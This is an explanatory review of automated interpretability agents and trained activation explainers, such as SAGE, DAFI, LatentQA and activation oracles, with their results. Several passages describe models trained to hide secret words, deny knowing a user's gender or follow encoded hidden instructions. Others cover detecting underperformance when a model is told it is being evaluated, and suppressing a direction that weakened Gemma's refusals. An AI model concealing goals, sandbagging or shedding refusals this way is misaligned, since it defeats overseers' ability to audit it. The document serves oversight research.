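An agent can use these tools to get a picture of an empty field and test whether a neuron for "grass near animals" also responds to grass without animals. In one experiment, MAIA generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether a neuron responded to the bow tie in both settings.

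The researchers built 85 artificial neurons from models that locate objects in images, so that they could check the descriptions against known answers. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Paid judges saw the true label and two competing descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time. Human interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools, and for these neurons the judges preferred MAIA's description to the human one 53% of the time, so the two were about equal. The test used only concepts simple enough for an object detector to recognise, so it leaves out many real neurons, such as those that respond to edges.

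For real neurons, the team tested whether labels predicted activations on new images. A language model used the labels from MILAN, MAIA and the human researchers to write prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and for images that should not. A second model then chose the seven prompts from the combined pool that best fitted each label, and an image generator produced the pictures. The table shows the neurons' average activation on these pictures (higher is better).

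| Vision model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models, but CLIP-Dissect, an older automatic method that runs no experiments, came very close to MAIA on two of them. MAIA's advantage over MILAN was concentrated in later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's labels scored 7.10 and MILAN's 5.41, while in the first residual block MILAN was slightly ahead (0.82 to 0.78). In another test, people read a description and had to pick which of four sets of images activated the neuron strongly. Depending on the vision model, they were right 65–79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48–66% with MILAN's and 70–85% with human researchers'.

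The benefit of experiments is clearer when the images that most activate a neuron are misleading. The researchers trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each strongly associated with one type of background in the training images. A neuron's top images therefore tend to show both a breed and its background, and give little indication of which one the neuron responds to. MAIA tested 50 neurons and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier using only these neurons was 83.7% accurate on test images with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original. Accuracy was 78.6% when neurons were selected using captions from MILAN, and 69.0% using captions that GPT-4V wrote from the top images alone, even though MAIA also uses GPT-4V.

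MAIA's failures came partly from its tools. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none at all, and the image generator might draw a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. An agent that relies on such an image will draw the wrong conclusion. With a better image generator, average activation on a subset of neurons rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but it did not rise for DINO.

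MAIA also made reasoning mistakes. In one run, a generated underwater scene activated the neuron more than any earlier image, and MAIA stopped and gave a label specific to that picture. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they told it to update its hypotheses only when new images produced higher activations. This is a bad rule because a hypothesis often fails when an image that should activate the neuron does not. The researchers concluded that MAIA still needed human supervision. Weaker models did worse. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated.

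Later papers use the same design with newer models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version with open models that run locally, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Several hypotheses for each feature

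Language models are easier to experiment on, because the agent can write the test inputs itself and does not depend on an image generator. *SAGE*, from November 2025, uses this to explain sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. GPT-5 does all the reasoning, in several separate roles:

1. **Propose.** From the ten excerpts that activate the feature most, the explainer writes four hypotheses. At least one must be a negative control, a claim about what should not activate the feature.
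2. **Test.** For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a short text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is true. The system runs the text through the subject model and records the activation at each token.
3. **Decide.** An analyser accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines its wording, or keeps it for now and tries a different text to find out why the prediction failed.
4. **Review.** A reviewer looks for gaps and contradictions and can order more tests, for up to three rounds. The final description combines all the hypotheses that survived, so a feature with two unrelated patterns can get both in its label.

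The developers give the example of a feature in layer 23 of the language model Qwen3-4b. Its one-pass label was English negative contractions using "n't". If that label were right, any sentence with "don't", "won't", "isn't" or "can't" would activate the feature. SAGE's second test contained "won't" and its tenth contained "don't", but the activation was zero both times.

Both words are negative contractions that end in "'t", so these two results show that neither the meaning nor the ending is enough to activate the feature. The agent revised the description to "'t" directly after "can". According to the final version, the feature activates moderately on "can't", despite differences in punctuation and line breaks, and occasionally on other tokens.

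The correction improves the label's precision. Suppose one in ten negative contractions in ordinary text is "can't". The original label has a recall of 1, because it covers everything that activates the feature, but a precision of only 0.1. The revised label has a precision and recall of about 1. If all ten top excerpts contained "can't", both labels would fit them perfectly, and the excerpts would provide a one-pass explainer with no evidence for the narrower label.

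In another example, SAGE tested a feature labeled "multithreading synchronization" on sentences about ordinary locks, such as "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, and the revised description covers only locks in program code.

SAGE can still miss a pattern that the top excerpts leave out, because all four hypotheses come from those excerpts. For the neuron that responds to years and "Korean", the agent would test two-digit years, page numbers and prices, and find "Korean" only by luck.

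*SAGE* compares the agent with Neuronpedia's one-pass labels on features from three models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Gemma-2-2b. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods, so neither had the advantage of a stronger model. The first measure, generative accuracy, is the share of new sentences written from a description that activate the feature to at least half its highest known level. The second, predictive accuracy, is a simulation score on excerpts with high, medium and low activations. The figures below are averages over four layers per model.

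| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one-pass | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-pass | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose by only 0.02 to 0.13. The larger gain is partly to be expected, because SAGE revises its descriptions using the same kind of test, which pushes them towards wording that passes. Generative accuracy is also close to a measure of precision, so a description can score well by being too narrow. For a feature that responds to "can't", the description "can't at the start of a sentence" would score as highly as "can't". The predictive gain is therefore more informative, and for Qwen3-4b it is close to zero. The sample was also small, with ten features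 per layer and 120 in all.

### Ranking hypotheses and searching for features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (May 2026) use a similar loop but choose between hypotheses by their average rank on the seven metrics mentioned earlier. These include the similarity between the description and the activating texts, and two statistics on how well the description's test prompts separate from the controls. After each round, the agent looks at the weakest metrics and proposes a revision. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. It did this for a feature whose two leading hypotheses were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies".

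One of their worked examples is a feature first labeled "expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The label misses the feature's most obvious property, that it responds to informal French. In the table below, the effect size is the difference, in standard deviations, between the feature's average activation on prompts that should activate it and on matched controls.

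| Description (shortened) | Average rank | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Informal French in technology and online communication (round 2) | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| French colloquial expressions about technology and troubleshooting (round 1) | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| Informal French about technology, with pragmatic usage (round 4) | 3.21 | 1.39 |
| Informal French about technology and troubleshooting (round 3) | 3.50 | −0.72 |
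| Knowledge and understanding about technology (first label) | 4.07 | 0.00 |

The agent found the French in the first round and kept it in every later one, so the correction is probably real. The ranking of the revisions is much less reliable. The descriptions from rounds 1 and 3 are nearly the same, but one has an effect size of 2.24 and the other −0.72. The negative value would mean that the controls activated the feature more than the prompts meant to activate it. The scores probably differ because each hypothesis has its own small set of test prompts. Two dozen prompts can reveal a gross error such as a missing language, but seem too few to choose between similar wordings.

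On a larger sample of Gemma 2 features, a revised description ranked above the first label for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini wrote the hypotheses, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a consistent improvement over one-pass labels. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each first label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would give, and with GPT-4o-mini the first label ranked first more often than the 20% expected by chance. A fairer test would compare the first label with only the final revision, on new prompts.

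Their other loop finds the features to explain. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features per layer, so a user who wants to know how a model represents Spanish must first find the relevant ones. The user supplies groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages. The system clusters the prompts by how similar their activations are, then tests every feature for higher activation in one group than in the others. It corrects for the number of comparisons and discards small differences, and a language model screens the remaining features. The statistical tests alone let through far too many features. They returned 3,394 candidates for Semitic languages, of which the screening kept 6, and 753 for Germanic languages, of which it kept 30.

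The same search works on neurons. Other researchers had spent about a day tracing by hand how a small model of Python code closes quotation marks, and had identified four important neurons. The search found two of them in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it does not distinguish between the groups of prompts. A search like this can only find features that separate the groups the user provides.

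Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the system on a safety question by asking it to find features related to explosives. When they suppressed the direction it found, Gemma 2 became less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives but still refused an unrelated illicit request. This supports a claim about how the direction affects the model's output, not only about which inputs activate it, although the evidence comes from very few prompts.

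### Testing inputs and outputs together

Most of these experiments concern what activates a feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present DAFI, an agent that maintains three hypotheses: what activates the feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are related. DAFI runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for up to ten rounds. When a hypothesis fails its test, the agent revises only that hypothesis and keeps the evidence for the others.

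For inputs, DAFI writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B the share of the second group that does not, the input score is

S = 2AB / (A + B).

This score is low if either share is low. For the "can't" feature, the label "negative contractions" would have a high B, because the feature is inactive on texts without contractions, but a low A, because it is also inactive on most negative contractions. To test the feature's effect on outputs, the agent amplifies it and records which next tokens become more or less likely. A description gains credit for covering tokens that become more likely and loses credit for covering those that become less likely.

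Of the 215 features whose descriptions both passed their tests, 71% had outputs that did not simply repeat the input concept. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and the agent could not establish a connection between the two.

DAFI can also find some patterns that the top excerpts leave out by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and measuring the feature's activation each time. For the neuron that responds to years and "Korean", this scan would probably find "Korean" even if none of the top excerpts contained it. The scan is less suited to patterns that need a longer context, although the agent can change the template. Starting from the scan gave a slightly lower final input score on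 average than starting from ordinary excerpts (88.5% against 91.4%), but in one of the paper's examples it found activating tokens that the available excerpts lacked.

The table compares DAFI with other systems on features of Gemma-2-2B. Token Change, the one-pass method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes a feature by the tokens whose probability it changes. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, received written instructions and access to the same measuring pipeline.

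| System | Features tested | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% |

DAFI's own input score rose from 82.1% for its first hypotheses to 91.4% after revision. This is a more direct comparison than counting how often some revision beats the first hypothesis, but it still somewhat overstates the improvement, because the agent uses the same scores as feedback and keeps its best round. As a partial check on the judging of output descriptions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rescore the final descriptions from the same evidence. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched 87% of the original ones.

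The agent also improved with practice, without changes to any model's weights. After each successful revision it stores a note on the mistake and how it fixed it, and it consults these notes on later features. Working through 120 features raised the share of unseen features for which all three hypotheses passed from 58% to 92%, and most of the gain came in the first 20. The notes also helped when the researchers moved the agent to a different subject model, raising the input score from 75.3% to 80.5%.

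Claude Code's results are the most direct evidence on whether general models are enough. With no limit on its budget, it got the highest input score in the table, but on only 25 features and with more than 17 times as many tokens as DAFI. Even then it scored lower than DAFI on outputs, and with a limited budget it scored lower on both. A strong general agent can apparently work out for itself how to test what activates a feature. For now, a purpose-built loop seems to help mainly by using fewer tokens and by directing more of the search to how the feature affects outputs.

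## The case for training explainers end to end

The agents described so far work only with a neuron's or feature's response to each token, not with activation vectors. Off-the-shelf language models learn from text, so they have little training in interpreting vectors with thousands of entries. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) therefore consider hand-designed agents limited by general models that are "not specialized for interpretability". They work at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, and one of them, Sarah Schwettmann, also co-wrote the paper that introduced interpretability agents.

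Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* (2026). Many questions about a network are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. For example, finding what inside a network causes a behaviour may take a long search, but an experiment can test a proposed cause. Steinhardt calls such tasks self-verifiable. If a program can run the check, the result can serve as a training signal without anyone writing labels. Data is also plentiful, since Llama 3.1 70B alone has 2.3 million neurons, each with an activation at every token of any text. Explainers should therefore improve with more data and compute, as models have in mathematics and coding, where answers are also easy to check.

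Specialised training could produce a good explainer before general models become good at the job, and organisations without a frontier model could build one. Steinhardt argues that waiting for general models to improve would take too long, because they will become superhuman overseers only once AI systems are superhuman in general.

Transluce's first evidence for this came from describing neurons. In 2024 its researchers ranked candidate descriptions by a form of simulation score and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on the best ones. According to Steinhardt, the trained model outperformed GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger. The result is evidence that specialised training can make up for size, but GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so it doesn't show that a small explainer would beat a general model today. This kind of training also gives little reward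 for mentioning a neuron's weaker patterns, because they barely affect a simulation score. The explainer could also learn phrasings that suit the model making the predictions. Transluce replied that this was probably happening to some extent, but that higher-scoring descriptions did look better when its researchers checked them by hand.

### Task, training and readable output

Transluce's recipe has three steps. Researchers first choose a task that an explainer can do well only by learning something important about the subject model's internals. They then train the explainer on many examples. Finally, they need a way for people to access what it has learned, because an accurate explainer that people can't understand would be a second opaque network.

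The main task so far is predicting from the subject model's activations what it will do. Another proposed task is predicting the result of an intervention, such as what the model will write after someone overwrites part of an activation. A third is finding neurons whose removal switches a behaviour off. For example, an agent might receive the description "refuses requests about explosives" and return a list of neurons. A program would then set those neurons to zero, run the model on test prompts and give a higher reward the fewer refusals remained. The reward would also have to fall if unrelated answers got worse, since removing every neuron would stop the refusals too.

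Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) extends the idea to almost any experiment that researchers can write as a short program. The explainer would train on the programs and their printed outputs, learning to predict each output from the code and earlier outputs. For example, a program could give the subject model some tasks with and without a notice that it is being evaluated, and measure the difference in quality. If the program prints the difference first and the type of task second, the explainer has to predict the type of task from the difference. In effect, it learns to find tasks on which the model underperforms when told it is being evaluated.

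The plan is to use about 100,000 programs with 10,000 sets of inputs each, or roughly a trillion tokens. It sets targets for each stage but reports no results yet. Transluce argues that the training data can never be wrong, because the answers come from running the code. The answers do match what the programs print, but many of the example programs use a language model to judge the subject model's replies, and a wrong judgment would still teach the explainer something false about the subject model.

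Researchers have tried several kinds of readable output, the simplest being plain-language answers to questions. Predictive concept decoders pass everything through a short list of concepts. Natural language autoencoders produce a text from which a second model rebuilds the activation. Transluce has also suggested rewarding an explainer for how well a reader can use its output to predict the subject model, with another language model replacing the human reader during training.

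### Does success at the task require understanding?

The argument assumes that an explainer that does the task well must have learned how the subject model works. This is true only if there is no easier way to do the task.

Suppose someone tells the subject model to imagine it is a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is. An explainer reads the activations and predicts that the reply will sound like a pirate. It may have detected an internal state that will shape the reply. Or it may have recovered the word "pirate" from the activations and guessed the same thing anyone who had read the prompt would guess, which is called text inversion. Both routes lead to the same correct prediction, so checking the prediction doesn't reveal which one the explainer used.

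An explainer can also draw conclusions that the subject model never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An explainer trained to predict users' backgrounds might make that inference itself and wrongly attribute it to the model. More data and compute may not solve this problem, because they could also make the explainer better at drawing such inferences.

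Interventions leave less room for these shortcuts. The prompt doesn't indicate which of 2.3 million neurons produce a refusal, so an agent that found them would have learned something about cause and effect in this network. A list of those neurons would still explain little without a description of what they do.

Some questions have answers that are hard to check, such as whether a model is deliberately doing poor work on safety research. When a reader raised this under Steinhardt's post, a reply argued that such properties should reduce to simpler concepts that researchers can check, and that a good enough explainer could learn how the concepts combine. No experiment yet supports this.

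### LatentQA: questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the first trained explainer to answer open-ended questions. Earlier systems, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, inserted activations into a copy of the subject model and had it generate text, without training it further. The results were often brittle because activations from the middle of a network differ from the inputs a model normally receives. *LatentQA* trained the copy to handle these activations.

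They call this copy the decoder. In the main experiments, both the decoder and the subject model start as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers run a prompt through the subject model and record its activations at layer 15, where they expect the richest meaning. They then insert these vectors into the decoder at layer 0, in the positions just before a written question, which gives the decoder as many layers as possible to process them.

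The harder problem was finding correct answers to train on, since nobody knows the true description of an activation. So the researchers gave the subject model an instruction and assumed that its activations would reflect it. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote thousands of instructions, turned each into a dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about it. For an instruction to talk like a pirate, the question might be how the assistant will speak, and the answer "Like a pirate". Other questions are about things the instruction only implies. The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 give the model a goal, 3,359 give it a persona and 8,703 give it some information.

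In part of the data, the decoder receives only activations from the tokens after the instruction, such as those in the question about the sky. If it always received activations from the instruction, it could read off the word "pirate". The task is still possible because attention has already carried information about the instruction to the later tokens. Decoders trained on a simpler dataset often failed to generalise.

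The answers can still be wrong, because they describe the instruction rather than a measured internal state. A model that ignored the pirate instruction would still get the label "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored instructions, so they worded the instructions more strongly and had a more capable model write some of the dialogues.

Training uses the standard loss for language models, applied only to the answer:

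L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | a, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here a is the inserted activations, q is the question and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Suppose the answer is "A pirate", with one token per word, and the decoder gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.41. If training raises the probability of "pirate" to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33. Training adjusts a small set of weights added to the decoder and leaves the subject model unchanged.

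In one test, the subject model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received activations from the user's messages only, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation except the instruction. The decoder identified the person more often than GPT-4 did, by 2.7 percentage points on an easy list and 18.7 points on a list of only scientists. So the decoder could extract information from the activations that was not in the visible conversation. But the subject model had processed the hidden instruction before the user's messages, so the decoder may have recovered little more than a name.

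In a second test, the decoder had to state facts about a subject, such as which sport LeBron James plays, from activations on a phrase that mentions him. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained for each task, and 32% for Patchscopes. The advantage over Patchscopes shows how much the training helped. It is weaker evidence that the decoder reads facts from activations, because the decoder is a copy of Llama and can supply the sport from its own weights once it has recovered James's name.

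The steering experiments are harder to explain by text inversion. Researchers can pick a question and a desired answer, calculate which change to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and train the subject model to make that change. Pan and colleagues used this method to try to make a model unbiased. They measured bias as the gap in log-likelihood between a stereotyped sentence and a lightly edited version without the stereotype. The average gap fell from 4.05 to 3.70, and the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 64.3% to 60.9%. None of the other methods they tried, including prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, significantly improved both measures. The effect is small, but it suggests that the decoder's answers depend on properties of the activations that also influence what the subject model writes.

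LatentQA also gave some early support to the claim about scale. Loss on new questions fell as the training data increased from a quarter of the full set to half and then to all of it. Accuracy on the list of scientists also rose with model size, from 12% with 1 billion parameters to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion. The subject model and the decoder grew together in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from larger subject models representing the persona more clearly.

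### Activation oracles: a broader training mixture

LatentQA's training data covered only a few kinds of instruction. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training would produce an explainer that could answer questions unlike any it had trained on. They trained these explainers, called oracles, for three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B) and for Claude Haiku 3.5. The details below are for the open models.

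An activation oracle, like LatentQA's decoder, starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition. This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without separate calibration. Replacing h, as LatentQA did, worked badly at this depth because the lengths of the oracle's internal vectors grew 100,000-fold during training.

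The training mixture has about a million examples from three sources.

| Source | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA's hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer open-ended questions about the model's instructions |
| Seven classification datasets | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example on whether a review is negative |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the text just before or just after the activations |

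Context prediction is the new source of training data. In the text "Back in 1959 the Korean government", the oracle might receive the activation at "the" and have to write either the words before it, "Back in 1959", or the words after it, "Korean government". The other two sources depend on labels, but here the answer is already in the text, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like from web pages and chat logs.

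Context prediction differs from the task in Transluce's argument because the correct continuation comes from the corpus, not the subject model. An oracle can do well by knowing what text usually comes next, even if the subject model would have written something else. Predicting the preceding text is text inversion by design. Context prediction may still be useful as general practice in extracting information from activations, and the best evidence for this is its effect on other tasks.

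Karvonen and colleagues measured that effect on Qwen3-8B. They compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one with only hidden instructions and classification, and the other with 60% context prediction. The second did better on most tests, although it contained far fewer labelled questions. The full mixture of a million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity helped. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture came first in ten and was within the margin of error in the other two. Training Qwen3-8B took only about 10 hours on a single H100 chip.

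More variety in the training data did not always help. Adding questions about SAE features, based on about 45,000 automatically generated descriptions, brought modest gains on some classification tasks but little or no improvement on the harder tests. The oracle got much better at describing features but did not surpass GPT-5 mini, an off-the-shelf model. Because the oracle learned from automatic descriptions and not from a check against the features' behaviour, this did not fully test Transluce's argument.

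### Results on four auditing tasks

The main tests were auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to uncover it. Three of the four involved secrets:

- **Taboo.** Twenty versions of Gemma each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it.
- **User gender.** Versions of Gemma behave as if the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it.
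- **Secret side constraint.** A version of Llama follows an extra instruction, written in an encoding called base64, without revealing it.

The oracle received activations from a prompt demanding the secret, which the model did not reveal, and then a direct question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" On all three tasks, it beat every earlier method that uses a model's internals. It was right 21% of the time on Taboo, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and 59% of the time on the side constraint, compared with 52%.

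On Taboo and user gender, it also matched or beat the best method that uses only the model's text, but it did worse on the side constraint. That method has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is", and on the side constraint this often made the model reveal the instruction.

In the fourth task, the researchers trained Qwen and Gemma models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They ran the original and the retrained model on the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. The task also tested an agent and a trained explainer working together, because an agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers, could question both models, and then guessed what the training had been about. The average score was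 about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic but not that the advice was harmful. Higher scores may not have been possible, since only one of the six models showed significant misalignment outside its topic.

The oracle beat the best earlier method on two of the four tasks and tied with it on a third. It needed much less work per task than the hand-built pipelines it competed with, but it still needed some tuning. For each secret, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Results also depended on the choice of activations. On Taboo, an oracle trained only on LatentQA's data improved from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received one well-chosen activation instead of the whole sequence. That gain is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the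 best earlier method, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find out which token's activation to use.

### Models the oracle had never seen

The oracle trained only on activations from the original models, but on Taboo it had to explain activations from versions later trained on a secret word, such as "moon". The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle's weights did not contain it as the answer, because the oracle started as a copy of the original model from before that training. Without useful information from the activations, the oracle could only guess. This makes Taboo a stronger test than the question about LeBron James, where recovering the name was enough.

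The oracle had to generalise to activations from a changed model and to questions asking for a secret word, which were absent from its training. In the harmful-advice task, it also had to interpret the difference between two activations, a kind of input it had never received. The side constraint is less convincing because the prompt contains the hidden instruction in encoded form, and an explainer could in principle recover the encoded text and translate it.

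The transfer probably works because further training changes a model only slightly, so most directions in its activations keep their meaning. Narrow training can also leave unusually obvious traces. To reduce this risk, the Taboo and gender models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation. Karvonen and colleagues still describe their tests as simplified, because a real developer's training changes a model in many more ways at once.

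They also tested the oracle on invented people. They trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional characters, shuffling favourite foods, sports and other details so that the name gave no clue. The oracle then received activations from the sentence "My name is", followed by the character's name, and had to answer questions about details such as the character's favourite food. Text inversion could recover only the name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but simpler training mixtures did about as well.

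The retrained open models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of the facts they had learned. Some of the missing facts may not have been in the activations, because a model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a question requires it. The improvement over the untrained copy is evidence that the oracle reads information beyond the words of the prompt, though later critics have questioned how often it does so.

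The oracle also never learned to express uncertainty, and it often gives a definite answer when it is guessing. On Taboo, nearly four out of five of its answers were wrong.

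## Predictive concept decoders

A reader has nothing to check an activation oracle's answer against, because the oracle works on whole activation vectors and its own processing is as hard to follow as the subject model's. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues at Transluce proposed predictive concept decoders (PCDs) to address this. A PCD's encoder turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and its decoder has to answer questions from that list alone. A reader who doubts an answer can then inspect the list. Steinhardt, who worked on the system, argues in *Scalable end to end interpretability* (2025) that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition.

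All the experiments use one subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because it is a small model from 2024, the results don't show how well the method works on current frontier models.

### From an activation to sixteen concepts

The encoder reads the residual stream at layer 15, where the activation a at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. It has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in activation space, and it computes

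a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc).

The matrix W_enc has one row per concept. Multiplying it by a gives each concept a score, and b_enc adds a learned constant to each score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, with k = 16 in the main version. W_emb has one column of 4,096 numbers per concept, and a′ is the sum of the 16 chosen columns, each multiplied by its concept's score. This step is called re-embedding.

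Suppose the dictionary has only five concepts and k is 2. If the scores are 3.1, 0.2, 2.4, −1.0 and 0.9, TopK returns 3.1, 0, 2.4, 0 and 0. Then a′ is 3.1 times the first concept's column plus 2.4 times the third's.

So far this is much like a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But an SAE learns to make a′ as close as possible to a, while a PCD's a′ only has to be useful to the decoder.

The decoder is a copy of the subject model with low-rank adapters. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter would have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The vectors a′ enter the decoder at layer 0, just before the question, as in the LatentQA system of Pan and colleagues.

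The encoder never receives the question. If it did, it could work out the answer itself and use the concepts as a code, with one concept for "yes" and another for "no". The concepts would then reveal the answer but not how the activation supports it. Without the question, the encoder has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

A concept may not mean the same thing to the decoder as to a person. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so the encoder learns whatever concepts help this particular decoder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the decoder a very rough proxy for a human reader.

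### The size of the bottleneck

Choosing one concept out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Sixteen choices would take 240 bits, but the order of the list carries no information. There are 16! possible orders, which saves log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. The choice of concepts therefore carries

log₂ C(32768, 16) ≈ 240 − 44 = 196 bits per token.

An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, about 334 times the 196 bits needed to identify the active concepts. The encoder also passes on the sixteen concepts' scores, which would add 256 bits at the same precision. The total would then be 452 bits, less than 1% of the original activation.

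However, text needs far less space than activations. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits, and 196 bits are enough for eleven. In training, the subject model reads 32 tokens, or about 540 bits of text, and the encoder passes on concepts for 16 of them, or about 3,100 bits without the scores. In principle, the concepts could therefore carry the entire text. A simple linear encoder can't encode text nearly that efficiently, but the bottleneck is too wide to rule out text inversion.

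### Training on web text

The first training stage needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens each: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder receives only the activations from the middle, and the decoder predicts the suffix from the resulting concepts.

In a shortened example, the prefix might be "Back in 1959", the middle "the Korean government" and the suffix "devalued its currency". The decoder never receives the prefix, so it can use the date only if the subject model's attention layers have carried the date into the activations at "the Korean government" and the encoder includes it among the sixteen concepts.

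The loss has the same form as LatentQA's:

L = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a₁, …, a₁₆))

Here s₁ to s₁₆ are the suffix tokens, and E(a₁, …, a₁₆) stands for the encoded activations from the middle. The suffix so far serves as the question, and the next token is the answer. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder's adapters together.

As in the context prediction used for activation oracles, the correct answer at this stage comes from a web page, not from the subject model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to correct this in an oracle by replacing the web text with text the subject model had written. This raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.274, a smaller gain than they had hoped for. Huang and colleagues instead trained the decoder to match the subject model's probabilities for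 the next token, but the concepts then seemed to stop improving earlier.

A second problem is that many concepts die during training, meaning that they no longer reach the top sixteen for any token. In a run on 72 million tokens, this happened to nearly a third of them. A concept that TopK always sets to zero gets no signal from the main loss, so it is unlikely to recover. The researchers therefore added an auxiliary loss. For each activation a, it takes the 500 concepts that have the largest dot product with a among those inactive for the last million tokens, and adds

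L_aux = −(ε / 500) · Σᵢ wᵢ · a, with ε = 0.0001,

where wᵢ is concept i's row in W_enc. Reducing this loss turns each of these rows slightly towards a, which makes the concept more likely to be active on similar inputs. More than 90% of concepts then stayed active. Giving all rows the same length did not solve the problem, nor did starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number.

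### Learning to answer questions

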